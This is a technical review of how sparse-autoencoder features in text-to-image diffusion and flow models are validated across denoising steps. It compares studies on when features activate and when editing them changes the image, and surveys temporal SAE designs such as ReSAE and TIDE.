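# Validating the features of image generators distilled to one to four steps

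## What is a feature in an image generator, and what does it take to validate one?

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Many are diffusion models or the closely related flow models, which start with random noise and remove it over a series of passes through the network, commonly 20 to 50. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field try to break a model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that seem to stand for something a person can name, such as tiger stripes or people in the background. The name is a hypothesis that needs testing. Many tests examine at which passes the feature is active and at which passes changing it changes the picture. Distilled generators run in only one to four passes, so these tests have few passes to compare.

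### Denoising

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It takes a finished image $x_0$, draws a timestep $t$ at random, and mixes in the amount of noise that belongs to that timestep. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. The network receives $x_t$ and the number $t$ and predicts the noise; training reduces the squared error of that prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. The step-by-step recipe in *Image Generation Models* (2026) contains no sequence of images at any point. Each training example is one picture at one noise level.

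Generation chains these predictions together. Removing the predicted noise from $x_t$ gives an estimate of the clean image,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

and in the deterministic version of the method the sampler then moves to a lower timestep $s$ by putting part of the predicted noise back:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

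The result goes into the network again. An ordinary diffusion model cannot stop at the first estimate, because pure noise contains no information about which picture to make. The best prediction from pure noise is the mean of the data (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*), and a mean of many pictures is a blur. Flow models use the same loop, but the noised image lies on a straight line between picture and noise, and the network predicts the direction along that line. Most large models run the loop on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and decode it into pixels at the end.

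A timestep is a value on the noise scale, whereas a denoising step is one pass of the network followed by one update of the image. Song and colleagues showed that a sampler can use a short subsequence of the timesteps a model was trained on, without retraining. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports models trained with 4,000 timesteps and sampled with 25 to 4,000 steps, and 100 steps were enough for nearly the best image quality. Timestep 500 of 1,000 might come up at about the tenth step of a 20-step run and at about the twenty-fifth of a 50-step run.

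Most text-to-image models also use classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every denoising step the network runs twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. In the formula of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, with guidance strength $w$,

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

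So a guided model has two sets of internal activations per step, and anyone who edits a feature must decide which to edit.

### Two architectures

In a U-Net, the older design, the image goes through a down-sampling path that shrinks its spatial grid, a middle section at the lowest resolution, and an up-sampling path that restores the grid. Skip connections link the two paths directly. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a U-Net, and eleven of its blocks, or groups of layers, contain cross-attention, the operation through which positions in the image take in information from the prompt. Each block's name gives its location, as in down.2.1, mid.0 and up.0.1. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) switched these blocks off one at a time in SDXL Turbo, the distilled version of SDXL, and identified the four that mattered most. Switching off down.2.1 changed the whole composition.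 The up.0.0 block seemed to add local detail and up.0.1 most of the colour and texture, while the effect of mid.0 was hard to describe.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent image into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens alongside the prompt's tokens. In a U-Net, the image features attend to a text representation that stays fixed. Esser and colleagues instead gave text and image separate streams, each with its own weights, and joined them in the attention operation so that information flows both ways. FLUX.1 has both these double-stream blocks and single-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens share one set of weights, according to *SHIFT* (2026). Both models combine the timestep with a summary of the prompt and use the result to rescale, shift and gate the activations inside each block.

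### Features and interventions

At each position of the image grid a block produces an activation vector of perhaps a thousand or more numbers. Single numbers in that vector rarely correspond to anything nameable, since networks appear to store many more concepts than they have dimensions by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Surkov and colleagues, an encoder computes the coefficients and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

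$$s = \sigma\big(W^{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{act}}\big), \qquad h' = W^{\mathrm{dec}}s + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Training makes $h'$ resemble $h$ while keeping most entries of $s$ at zero. A common way to guarantee the zeros is to keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each vector. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a variant that keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some vectors get more features than others.

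A feature is one column of the decoder matrix, $\mathbf{f}_\rho$, together with its coefficient at each position. For SDXL Turbo, the dictionary had 5,120 features per block, four times the length of the activation vector, with $k$ between 10 and 160. The training data were each block's updates (its output minus its input) on a 16 by 16 grid of positions for 1.5 million prompts, or 384 million vectors per block. Because the same SAE is used at every position, each feature has a spatial map $S^\rho$ of its strength, which a researcher can lay over the finished image to see where the feature was active. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram instead average the activations over the image before encoding them, so their features have a strength for the whole image but no location.

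To intervene, one adds a multiple of the feature vector to the update $\Delta D$ of the block, and hence to its output:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho.$$

The array $A$ sets the strength and sign at each position $(i,j)$, so the same formula can add tiger texture to a face or remove it from a tiger. Adding the vector directly, instead of editing $s$ and decoding the result, avoids introducing the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

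In a guided model, an intervention may fail because of the choice of pass and not because of the feature. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both passes of SDXL, no stripes appeared, even at twice the strength that worked when they edited the prompted pass alone. They got the best results by adding the feature to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the other. The guidance formula helps explain this. If the edit shifts both predictions by the same amount $\delta$, the guided prediction moves by only $(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta$. Editing the prompted pass alone moves it by $(1+w)\delta$, and editing the two passes with opposite signs moves it by $(1+2w)\delta$. This is only a rough account, because real edits will not shift the two predictions equally.

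### What a label has to survive

A feature is usually labelled "sunglasses" because the images on which it is strongest all show sunglasses. This is a start, but *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) rightly calls such evidence merely correlational. A reliable label has to pass checks for sensitivity (the feature is active when sunglasses are present), specificity (it is inactive otherwise) and causality (changing the feature changes the sunglasses and little else). In a many-step model, the label also has to specify the steps at which it applies.

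Surkov and colleagues used indirect measures to quantify the checks that do not involve time. For specificity, they took ten images at random from the top 5% for each feature and compared them in pairs with CLIP, a model that scores how similar two images, or an image and a text, are in content. Features from down.2.1 averaged 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random images, 0.65 for the block's individual neurons and 0.89 for images made from the same prompt. This suggests that a feature's strongest examples have something in common. But the score doesn't cover weaker activations, and a feature whose strongest examples are very similar can have weaker ones that vary widely. The measure in *Revelio*, the spread of class labels among a feature's top ten images, has the same limitation.

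Measuring sensitivity requires a written label for each feature. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, wrote captions for the down.2.1 features, and the team generated images from the 100 prompts in its collection most similar to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in the picture in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for a random baseline. It covered more than 30% of the picture in 27% of them, compared with 0.1% for the baseline. The 40% shortfall combines at least three problems: features that miss their concept, captions that describe the feature badly, and images in which the generator ignored the prompt. The captions for the other blocks were too poor to use.

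To test causality, the same team switched off everything else in the block, ran the generator on an empty prompt with one feature turned on, and compared the image with the caption. The average similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that naturally activate the feature strongly and 0.12 for random images, so turning the feature on does most of what the caption predicts. Whether it does "little else" depends on the block. Strongly suppressing an up.0.1 feature changed pixels by about 125 units (of a possible 765) inside the area where the feature had been active and by about 27 outside it. For down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116. (The original table's caption swaps inside and outside, but the accompanying text only makes sense on this reading.) A feature that governs composition can hardly be changed without moving the rest of the scene, so it would be unfair to hold it to the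 standard that suits a texture.

### Active at every step, effective at one

A feature's timing can mean two things, which need different evidence. Activation timing is the set of steps at which the feature is active, and recording its activations during a run is enough to establish it. Effect timing is the set of steps at which changing the feature changes the final image. Establishing it requires timed interventions, which edit the feature only at chosen steps.

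An invented example shows how much a feature's activation timing and effect timing can differ. A model draws a lighthouse on the left of a beach in 20 steps, and a feature labelled "lighthouse, left" is equally active in all of them. Removing the feature only at step 1 produces a picture of an empty beach. Removing it at any or all of steps 2 to 20 leaves the lighthouse in place, because the partly denoised image already contains the rough shape of a tower by step 2, and the network can recover the lighthouse from that shape without the feature. The feature's activation timing is therefore steps 1 to 20, while its effect timing is step 1.

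A feature that is never active at step 1 in normal runs may also alter the whole picture if someone adds it there, so the steps at which a feature can affect the image are not just a subset of the steps at which it is active. If removing a feature at a single step changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the feature has no role there, because neighbouring steps may compensate. Removing it over more steps guards against wrongly dismissing it.

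Something close to the lighthouse case occurs in a real model. Tinaz and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, a U-Net model, over 50 steps. They could predict roughly where objects would end up from features at the first step, and more accurately from features at the middle and last steps. But when they edited features to confine an object to one quarter of the image, they succeeded only in the early part of the run. They could not have discovered this limit by looking at activations alone.

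### Three things called a timestep

Sentences such as "this feature matters at early timesteps" conflate three facts about a many-step model. These are the timestep value the network receives, the position of the pass in the sampling sequence, and the repetition itself, in which the network processes an image that its own earlier output helped to make. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the sampling loop of FLUX.1 from its source code, and the loop has all three. It calls the transformer once per iteration with the next timestep value and the updated latent, while the prompt and the other inputs stay constant.

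The three change together in an ordinary run, so the word rarely causes confusion, but they can be separated. During training, the network receives the number without running a sequence or reading its own earlier output. The same number can also fall at different positions in the sequence, depending on how many steps the user requests. The lighthouse example depends on the feedback, since the later passes kept the tower only because an earlier pass had put it into their input.

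Step distillation, the training that turns a many-step model into a few-step generator, affects the three differently. The timestep number can remain as an input. *DifFRACT* (2026) documents that in FLUX.1[schnell], which produces images in four steps, the timestep still helps to set the scale, shift and gate of each double-stream block. The positions drop from dozens to four or fewer. Feedback is reduced even further, because a four-step run passes output from one step to the next only three times, and a one-step run never does, although its network may still receive a timestep.

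## What has been shown about when features act in many-step models?

In a many-step model, the layout of a picture settles early in the run and its fine texture settles late. Researchers first saw this order by varying the prompt or the guidance, without examining features. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) replaced the prompt partway through a run and saw no visible change when the new prompt applied only to the last 7% of the steps. In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) added and removed prompt words at chosen steps and concluded that layout forms first, then content, then material and style. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) switched guidance on for only part of the run. They found that guidance changes the composition early in the run, when noise is high, sharpens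 the image in the middle and has almost no effect at the end.

These experiments show when the prompt matters, but they do not identify the internal features through which it acts. Tinaz and colleagues looked for such features in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and edited them at different stages of generation. They report that edits can move objects only in the early stage, can change style in the middle stage, and change little except texture in the final stage. The claim about early control over layout is well supported, but the claim about style is weaker because the experiment favoured the middle stage.

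### Reading the layout from the first step

The study recorded activations at three timesteps of 50-step runs: t = 1.0 (the first step, pure noise), t = 0.5 (the middle) and t = 0.0 (the end). It covered the U-Net's middle block, which has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, and the nearest cross-attention block on each of the down-sampling and up-sampling paths, which have 16 by 16 grids. The team used 200,000 prompts to train a separate SAE with 5,120 features for every combination of block, timestep and guidance pass (with or without the prompt). Because the SAEs were trained separately, a feature at t = 1.0 doesn't correspond to the feature with the same number at t = 0.5.

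To name the features, the team generated images from another 40,000 prompts and passed each finished image through three vision models. One listed the objects in the picture, another located them and the third traced their outlines. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) that met a threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Since the outlines come from the finished picture, a feature at t = 1.0 is named "dog" if it is active where a dog will later appear. Many features matched several names, which the team summarised by averaging their Word2Vec vectors. These vectors represent words as points in a space where words of similar use lie close together.

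In the next test, the team used 5,000 new prompts and tried to predict the outline of each object named in a prompt from the features alone. They marked the grid positions where the names of the most active features were close to the noun. In the middle block at the first step, the predicted and actual outlines had an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about two-fifths of their area. The prediction is rough, but at this point the model's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognisable. Measured accuracy had risen by t = 0.5 and then levelled off, partly because the reference outlines were sometimes worse than the late predictions. The up-sampling block gave the best predictions and the middle block the worst, as expected from its coarser grid.

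It is plausible that the first step already contains a layout, because the sampler in this study is normally deterministic. The starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture, and the network has both from the start. The layout could also be roughly predicted from the pass without the prompt, though less accurately, which suggests that the noise alone determines part of it. Some of the score may also come from patterns common to many pictures. Grass is usually at the bottom and sky at the top, and the team found some features at t = 1.0 that are active only in one corner or along one edge, whatever the image shows. A fair baseline for the 0.26 would be the score of a predictor that knows only where each kind of object usually appears.

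### Layer against timestep

Kim and colleagues compared more timesteps and more layers, but they used photographs. They added the noise for a given timestep to each photograph, passed the result through Stable Diffusion 1.5 once with an empty prompt, and trained a small classifier to recognise the subject from one layer's activations. This measures what a layer contains at a given noise level, but without a denoising run it cannot show when a feature affects a generated image.

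At timestep 25 of 1,000, where there is almost no noise, the classifier identified 37 breeds of cat and dog in photographs with 70% accuracy using the middle block and 89% using a block further along the up-sampling path. Each block's accuracy varied by only about two percentage points between timesteps 0 and 200. On Caltech-101, whose categories, such as elephants and sailing ships, differ plainly in shape, the two blocks were within a percentage point of each other throughout this range. The SAE features fit this pattern, as those in the middle block grouped pets by pose or position (animals on a blanket, dogs in profile), while many in the up-sampling block responded to a single breed. Features in the block after that responded more to textures such as grass.

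For distinguishing breeds, the layer mattered far more than the timestep, at least at low noise in this model. Other designs were more sensitive to the timestep. From timestep 25 to 200, the best layer's accuracy fell by 1.7 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5.6 in DiT, a diffusion transformer, and 8 in DeepFloyd IF, which denoises pixels directly instead of a compressed latent.

The gap between layers was also wider with an empty prompt. When Kim and colleagues added a guess at the breed to the prompt, accuracy rose from 70% to 85% in the middle block but by only two points in the up-sampling block. The classifier could then use breed information from the prompt as well as the photograph. A layer's contents at a given timestep therefore depend on the prompt, which matters when comparing these results with those of Tinaz and colleagues, who concentrated on the prompted pass.

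This study covers timesteps only up to 500, which leaves out the noisier half of the scale, where layout settles. At 500 the features already matched the categories less well. In the middle block, the spread of class labels among a feature's strongest Caltech-101 images was twice as large as at timestep 200, and in the up-sampling block the features trained on pets responded more to texture and low light. The features of Kim and colleagues have no location, so these results are not evidence that texture comes before layout.

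### Editing features at three stages

For their interventions, Tinaz and colleagues divided the run into an early stage (t from 1.0 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (0.2 to 0). With evenly spaced timesteps, these contain about 20, 20 and 10 of the 50 steps. They edited only the network's middle block, using a separate dictionary for each stage.

To move an object, they looked up all the features carrying its name, added their vectors in one quadrant of the grid and subtracted them elsewhere. For a block update $\Delta_{ij}$ at position $(i,j)$, a target quadrant $S$ and the set $C_o$ of features for object $o$, the edit is

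$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\sum_{c \in C_o}\mathbf{f}_c & \text{if } (i,j)\in S,\\[4pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c \in C_o}\mathbf{f}_c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The strength $\beta_{ij}$ is a constant $\beta$ multiplied by the size of the feature activations at that position. To change the style, the researchers chose a single feature and added its vector at every position. The three style features represented a cartoon look, paintings, and beach scenes with sea and sand, though beach scenes are more a subject than a style.

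The main examples show a bee, a book and a dog, but the success rates for layout come from edits that tried to place each of ten common objects in each quadrant of the image. An edit succeeded if a segmentation model located the object's centre in the intended quadrant. For style, the team used 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's names by any amount. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images.

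| Stage | Layout edit | Success | Style edit | Success | Average gain in similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Object appears in the chosen quadrant | 80% | Composition changes, style does not take hold | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | Object stays; distortions and local substitutions | 35% | Style changes, composition stays | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | Small changes of detail | 23% | Small changes of texture | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

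(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style. The values for the individual features average to the figures given here.)

An edit with no effect would score 25% on layout, because the object already lies in one of the four quadrants and one attempt in four would target that quadrant. Edits at the final stage are therefore indistinguishable from no edit. Edits at the middle stage do slightly better, perhaps because the features can still change what is in a region, even though the edit cannot move an object that is already there. In one attempt to move a book to the top left, a teacup there turned into a book while the original large book stayed where it was.

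Style edits worked best in the middle stage, where the average gain in similarity was about three times as large as at the other stages. It is too strong to say they worked only there, because they also raised the similarity 69% of the time in the early stage and 78% in the final stage. Those rates are modest, since a change in a random direction would raise it about half the time.

### The time or the feature?

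An edit can fail because it comes at the wrong time, or because the researcher chose the wrong feature, strength or block. This distinction also matters for a generator with only four steps, in which researchers have compared early and late edits.

Feature choice is a serious problem for the style result. The team picked the three style features by hand from the dictionary for t = 0.5, using their names and strongest images, but matched features at the other two timesteps automatically, taking whichever had the most similar Word2Vec average. This matching is least reliable at the start of the run (t = 1.0), where feature names are vaguer. The average similarity between different features' names was 0.43 there, compared with 0.34 at t = 0.0, so the nearest match is less informative. The naming method makes this worse because it names features after objects, and a painting style has no outline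 to trace. The beach feature succeeded in 96% of cases in the middle of the run, but its early counterpart succeeded in only 58%, and it is quite possible that the early feature was not about beaches.

The cartoon feature allows a better comparison because its matches had the same number, 1722, in all three dictionaries, and the paper describes its strongest images at all three timesteps as cartoon-like. Separately trained SAEs are unlikely to give matching features the same number by chance, so they may have started from the same initial weights. If they did, this match is probably closer than the others. The success rates were 77% early, 94% in the middle and 85% at the end, with average gains of 0.010, 0.019 and 0.007. The middle is still the best stage, but the early edit achieved about half its gain. The team also varied the strength of the cartoon edit at each stage and found no strength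 that reliably produced the style early or late. So timing seems to matter for style, but less than the overall averages suggest.

The same objection doesn't apply to the layout result, because the team looked up object features by name in each stage's own dictionary, which gives no stage an advantage. The features at t = 0.5 also predicted the positions of objects better than those at t = 1.0, so it is hard to argue that they failed to move a dog because they were unrelated to dogs.

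The strength of the edit is a bigger worry, because the constant $\beta$ was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. These values are not directly comparable, since the formula multiplies $\beta$ by activations that may differ in size between dictionaries, but a factor of ten is large. The middle-stage edits already distorted the images at 400, so higher values might only have done more damage. Measuring success rates over the same range of strengths at each stage would help settle this.

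The formula also adds the vectors with an adjustable strength in the hundreds or thousands but subtracts them with a strength of only one. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, the edit was much better at adding an object than at removing one. Early in the run there is no visible object to remove, but by the middle there is, and an edit that mainly adds will leave it in place, as happened with the book.

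The comparison is further complicated because the final stage has about half as many steps as the other two, and small effects can accumulate. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried switching guidance on or off at one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, apparently because it builds up over consecutive steps. For the final stage, though, the layout score is so close to the score with no edit that another ten steps would probably make little difference.

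Information can also bypass the edited block through the U-Net's skip connections. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that this leakage, together with the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance, is why early edits had to be so strong. They name the skip connections as a limitation and propose working on diffusion transformers instead. The leakage probably grows during the run, because the skip connections carry mostly noise at the start but by halfway carry a recognisable object, on a finer grid than the middle block has. A failed edit at that point shows only that editing the middle block by this method can no longer move the object. Editing several blocks might still move it.

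Differences in dictionary quality explain little by comparison. In the middle block, with 20 active features per position, the SAE for the prompted pass explained 63% of the activation variance at t = 1.0 and 57% at both other timesteps. The dictionaries for the middle and final timesteps were therefore equally good by this measure, but their style edits had very different effects.

Three features are also too few to assign "style" to a single time in the run. When Zhang and colleagues removed the name "Picasso" from a prompt during the first half of the run, the painting lost its style, but removing it during the next three-tenths had little effect. When they removed "Monet", the style survived the removal in the first half, but the brushstrokes disappeared with the later one. These are individual examples, but they suggest that a style built on shapes settles earlier than one built on brushwork.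 A cleaner experiment would add the same vector at every stage, which is possible with SAEs that cover all timesteps.

### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can also test timing without a dictionary. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues did this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025). They began each run with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched at a chosen step to a prompt with one added concept ("an old person"), and let the run finish. They then used a vision-language model to judge whether the concept was visible in the picture. They repeated this for every step and 100 random starting points to estimate how likely a concept is to appear if it is first added to the prompt at a given step. They discarded starting points that produced the concept even when the prompt didn't include it. The study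 covered five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and about 800 combinations of concept and context.

Style, colour, weather, season and time of day had to enter early. Age and gender could generally enter as late as the middle of the run, and accessories even later. In SDXL, a switch at 0.41 on a scale from 1 (noise) to 0 still added the accessory half the time. Concepts settled earlier in the flow models than in the diffusion models, but this comparison is rough because the same point on the scale may not correspond to the same amount of noise in both.

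Switching prompts during a run finds the latest step at which the new prompt can usefully start. Because the new prompt then stays in place until the end, the method does not isolate the steps at which a concept acts, as an edit confined to one stage does. An early switch that changes the style also covers the middle steps, so its success does not show that style forms early. The early deadline for style is therefore compatible with the finding that style edits work best in the middle.

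Later prompt switches may fail because the network pays less attention to the prompt as the image fills in. Balaji and colleagues found this pattern in their model's cross-attention, where the text had a strong influence at high noise and little at low noise. Adding a feature vector directly to the activations does not depend on that attention, so it could still change the style after the prompt no longer can. The two studies also used different models and different tests of success, and a "yes" from a vision-language model is a stricter test than any rise in CLIP similarity. Both results can be right if the first shows when the prompt has influence and the second shows when a feature does.

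Sammani and colleagues also found that timing depends on the rest of the scene. In SDXL, a prompt could add a baby to a playground later in the run than to a bus stop, while the reverse was true for a teenager. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, generally had to be added earlier than ordinary ones. When the team instead started with a concept in the prompt and then removed it, the concept tended to become permanent considerably earlier than expected from the insertion tests. Timing measured by adding a feature to one kind of scene may therefore be wrong for removing it or for a different scene.

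## How do sparse autoencoders follow a feature from one timestep to the next?

An experiment that adds the same feature at several stages of a run needs a rule for what counts as the same feature. The network doesn't provide one, since its activations at step 10 and step 30 are just two lists of numbers. The design of the SAE determines how they are connected. Tinaz and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each timestep, so they had to match features by name afterwards. Other designs build the connection into the dictionary, and each rests on a different assumption about what stays constant over a run.

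### One dictionary for every step

The simplest approach is to train one SAE on activations from all the timesteps. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) collected activations from all 50 steps of a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. They trained one SAE on an up-sampling block that mattered most for objects and another on a block that mattered most for style. Each SAE treats every activation vector as a separate example and never receives the timestep. The same decoder column therefore defines a feature at every step.

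The same column need not stand for the same thing throughout the run, so the method scores every feature again at each timestep. With $\mu_i(t,D)$ as the average activation of feature $i$ at timestep $t$ over a set of images $D$, the score for a concept $c$ is

$$\mathrm{score}_i(t,c) = \frac{\mu_i(t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,D_{\neg c})},$$

where $D_c$ contains the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ does not. (The published formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.) A high score means that the feature takes a larger share of the total activation when the concept is present. To erase a concept, the method multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number at every step. One feature out of 20,480 per timestep was enough for a style, and objects needed about two. After the edit, a classifier failed to recognise the erased style in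 97% of images but still recognised other styles and the objects in 98% or more.

The dictionaries were trained on 50-step runs but also worked in 100-step runs, which include timesteps absent from the training data. This suggests that features change little between neighbouring timesteps. The result doesn't show that one feature represents a style for the whole run, because the method selects features again at each timestep and may pick different ones. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also objects that unsupervised training can spread a concept over several features. Because the erasure covers every step, it doesn't show when a feature affects the image.

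Cywiński and Deja measured when information about style appears. They tried to identify an image's style from feature activations in the pass without the prompt, and accuracy began to rise at about step 30 of 100, later than for objects. In that pass, information about style can come only from the partly denoised image, so accuracy rises when the style becomes visible there, which may be later than the steps that produced it.

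### Giving the SAE the timestep

Activations at high noise have a different distribution from those at low noise, and a shared dictionary may spend features on describing that difference. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, tried to prevent this in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. Before encoding an activation $x$, their SAE rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the timestep:

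$$x_{\mathrm{mod}} = x\,(1+\mathrm{scale}(t)) + \mathrm{shift}(t).$$

The initial values come from the transformer's own timestep conditioning. The dictionary itself is still the same at every timestep.

Adding the timestep improved reconstruction only slightly over a plain shared dictionary, so most of the information needed for reconstruction was evidently available without it. On new data, averaged over 28 layers, the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction rose from 0.935 to 0.944. When the team trained on a random sixteenth of the image positions, both versions improved, and the similarity was 0.962 without the timestep and 0.964 with it.

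TIDE's training loss also penalises differences between adjacent timesteps. This may make features easier to follow, but it could also be part of the reason some features stay active for a long stretch. But the penalty cannot explain the main temporal finding, that the sparse features change abruptly at the timestep where contours appear in the image. Huang and colleagues interpret this change as a switch from coarse structure to detail. They did not compare edits at different steps, so the finding is evidence only of when features activate.

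### Keeping only what changes

In a dictionary shared across timesteps, a feature has one fixed vector and only its strength varies over the run. An alternative is to join the activations at one image position from every timestep into a single long vector and train an SAE on that. Each feature is then a sequence of vectors with one coefficient, so it has its own time course. But activations at neighbouring timesteps are similar. If a lawn appears at the third of six timesteps, a feature for the lawn has to include it again at the fourth, fifth and sixth. Training therefore favours features spread over the run, which give little information about when anything happened.

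The method in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, called ReSAE, removes the repeated part before training the SAE. The team recorded the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six timesteps about ten steps apart in 50-step runs. After standardising the activations $a_0,\ldots,a_5$ at each position, they fitted a linear prediction of each one from the one before it and kept the remainder:

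$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

They then trained one SAE on the sequence $[a_0, r_1, \ldots, r_5]$. It has 3,840 features, of which about 50 are active for each position's sequence. Running the predictions forward and adding the remainders restores the original activations, so the conversion loses no information. But it changes how training counts errors. If the linear prediction carries the lawn forward, a feature for the lawn now has to describe it only when it appears.

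Each feature's decoder vector has six parts, $u_0,\ldots,u_5$. To recover the feature's actual vectors $\phi_i$ at the six timesteps, the method applies the same predictions:

$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\phi_{i-1} + u_i.$$

If only $u_3$ is large, the feature is almost absent at first, appears at the third transition and then follows the linear prediction. The relative sizes of $u_1$ to $u_5$ therefore show when the feature's activation departs from its predicted course. They do not measure its effect on the image.

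The linear prediction alone explains 0.67 of the variance at the five later timesteps, and copying the previous activation explains 0.57. Adding ReSAE's reconstruction of the remainder raises the total to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for an SAE trained on the raw sequences. Without access to the true previous activation, the SAE trained on raw sequences reconstructs the activations better (0.58 against 0.47), as expected from its training objective.

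On the remainders, the published figures are 0.31 for ReSAE and 0.18 for the raw version, but both include the starting activation $a_0$, which is not a remainder. Over the five transitions alone, the averages are about 0.28 and 0.12. The relative advantage is therefore larger than the published figures suggest, but ReSAE still leaves nearly three-quarters of the change unexplained.

About 64% of ReSAE features have at least three-fifths of their profile (measured in squared size) at a single transition between timesteps, compared with 4% in the raw version. Some of this gap comes from the measure, which uses the same linear predictions that ReSAE's training removes. When the measure uses plain differences between neighbouring timesteps instead, the figures are 59% for ReSAE and 37% for the raw version.

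Late features were also hard to name, even with a precise time course. The paper's example, which is active on necklaces on display busts, was the only one of eight shortlisted late features whose six strongest images shared an object.

### Recovering the time of a prompt switch

To check the profiles against a known answer, the ReSAE team changed the prompt during generation. They used 290 pairs of prompts, such as one about a cat and one about a tiger, and switched from the first to the second after 9, 19, 29 or 39 of the 50 steps. They then compared each run with an unswitched run from the same starting noise and averaged the difference in feature activations over the edited object. A linear classifier was trained to predict the switch time from this average, with a chance accuracy of 25%.

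| Design | One feature spans all timesteps | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with the five most informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE per timestep, trained on the remainders | No | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| ReSAE | Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One shared dictionary | Yes | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| One SAE on raw sequences | Yes | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The separate SAEs do best at identifying when a change happened because each of their features exists at only one timestep, so the list of changed features is enough to identify the time. This task therefore doesn't require following a feature across the run, but showing that a particular feature appeared at one time and persisted does. Among the designs that can follow a feature, ReSAE was the most accurate.

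A classifier might also succeed just because earlier switches change the activations more. When the team removed the overall size of the difference, ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54, while the raw version's fell to 0.27, close to chance. With the same correction, a classifier given the difference in the original activations, without any SAE, reached 0.60. ReSAE's features therefore preserve most, but not all, of the timing information.

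The team also tried to read the switch time directly from the profiles of the five features that changed most, without training a classifier. This was correct in 60% of runs, the highest score among eight variants in the paper. The raw version attributed almost every switch to the first transition and scored 25%. In a control where the second prompt applied from the start, ReSAE correctly assigned 260 of the 290 runs to the first transition. The analysis specified in advance, which weighted features by their importance to the classifier and took the peak of the profile, scored 36%. Both 60% and 36% beat chance, but 36% is the safer estimate of how well the profiles work.

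A comparison with a TIDE-style dictionary on DiT, a transformer that generates images from class labels, is harder to interpret. The team switched the label at one of three times and used classifiers to identify which. With five features, ReSAE scored 0.62 and the TIDE-style dictionary 0.54, but the two were level once the size of the change in activations was removed. A classifier given only that size scored about 0.85 for ReSAE and 0.90 for the TIDE-style dictionary, higher than any classifier that used the individual features. On this task, the size of the change was therefore the best indicator of when the label switched, regardless of what the features represented.

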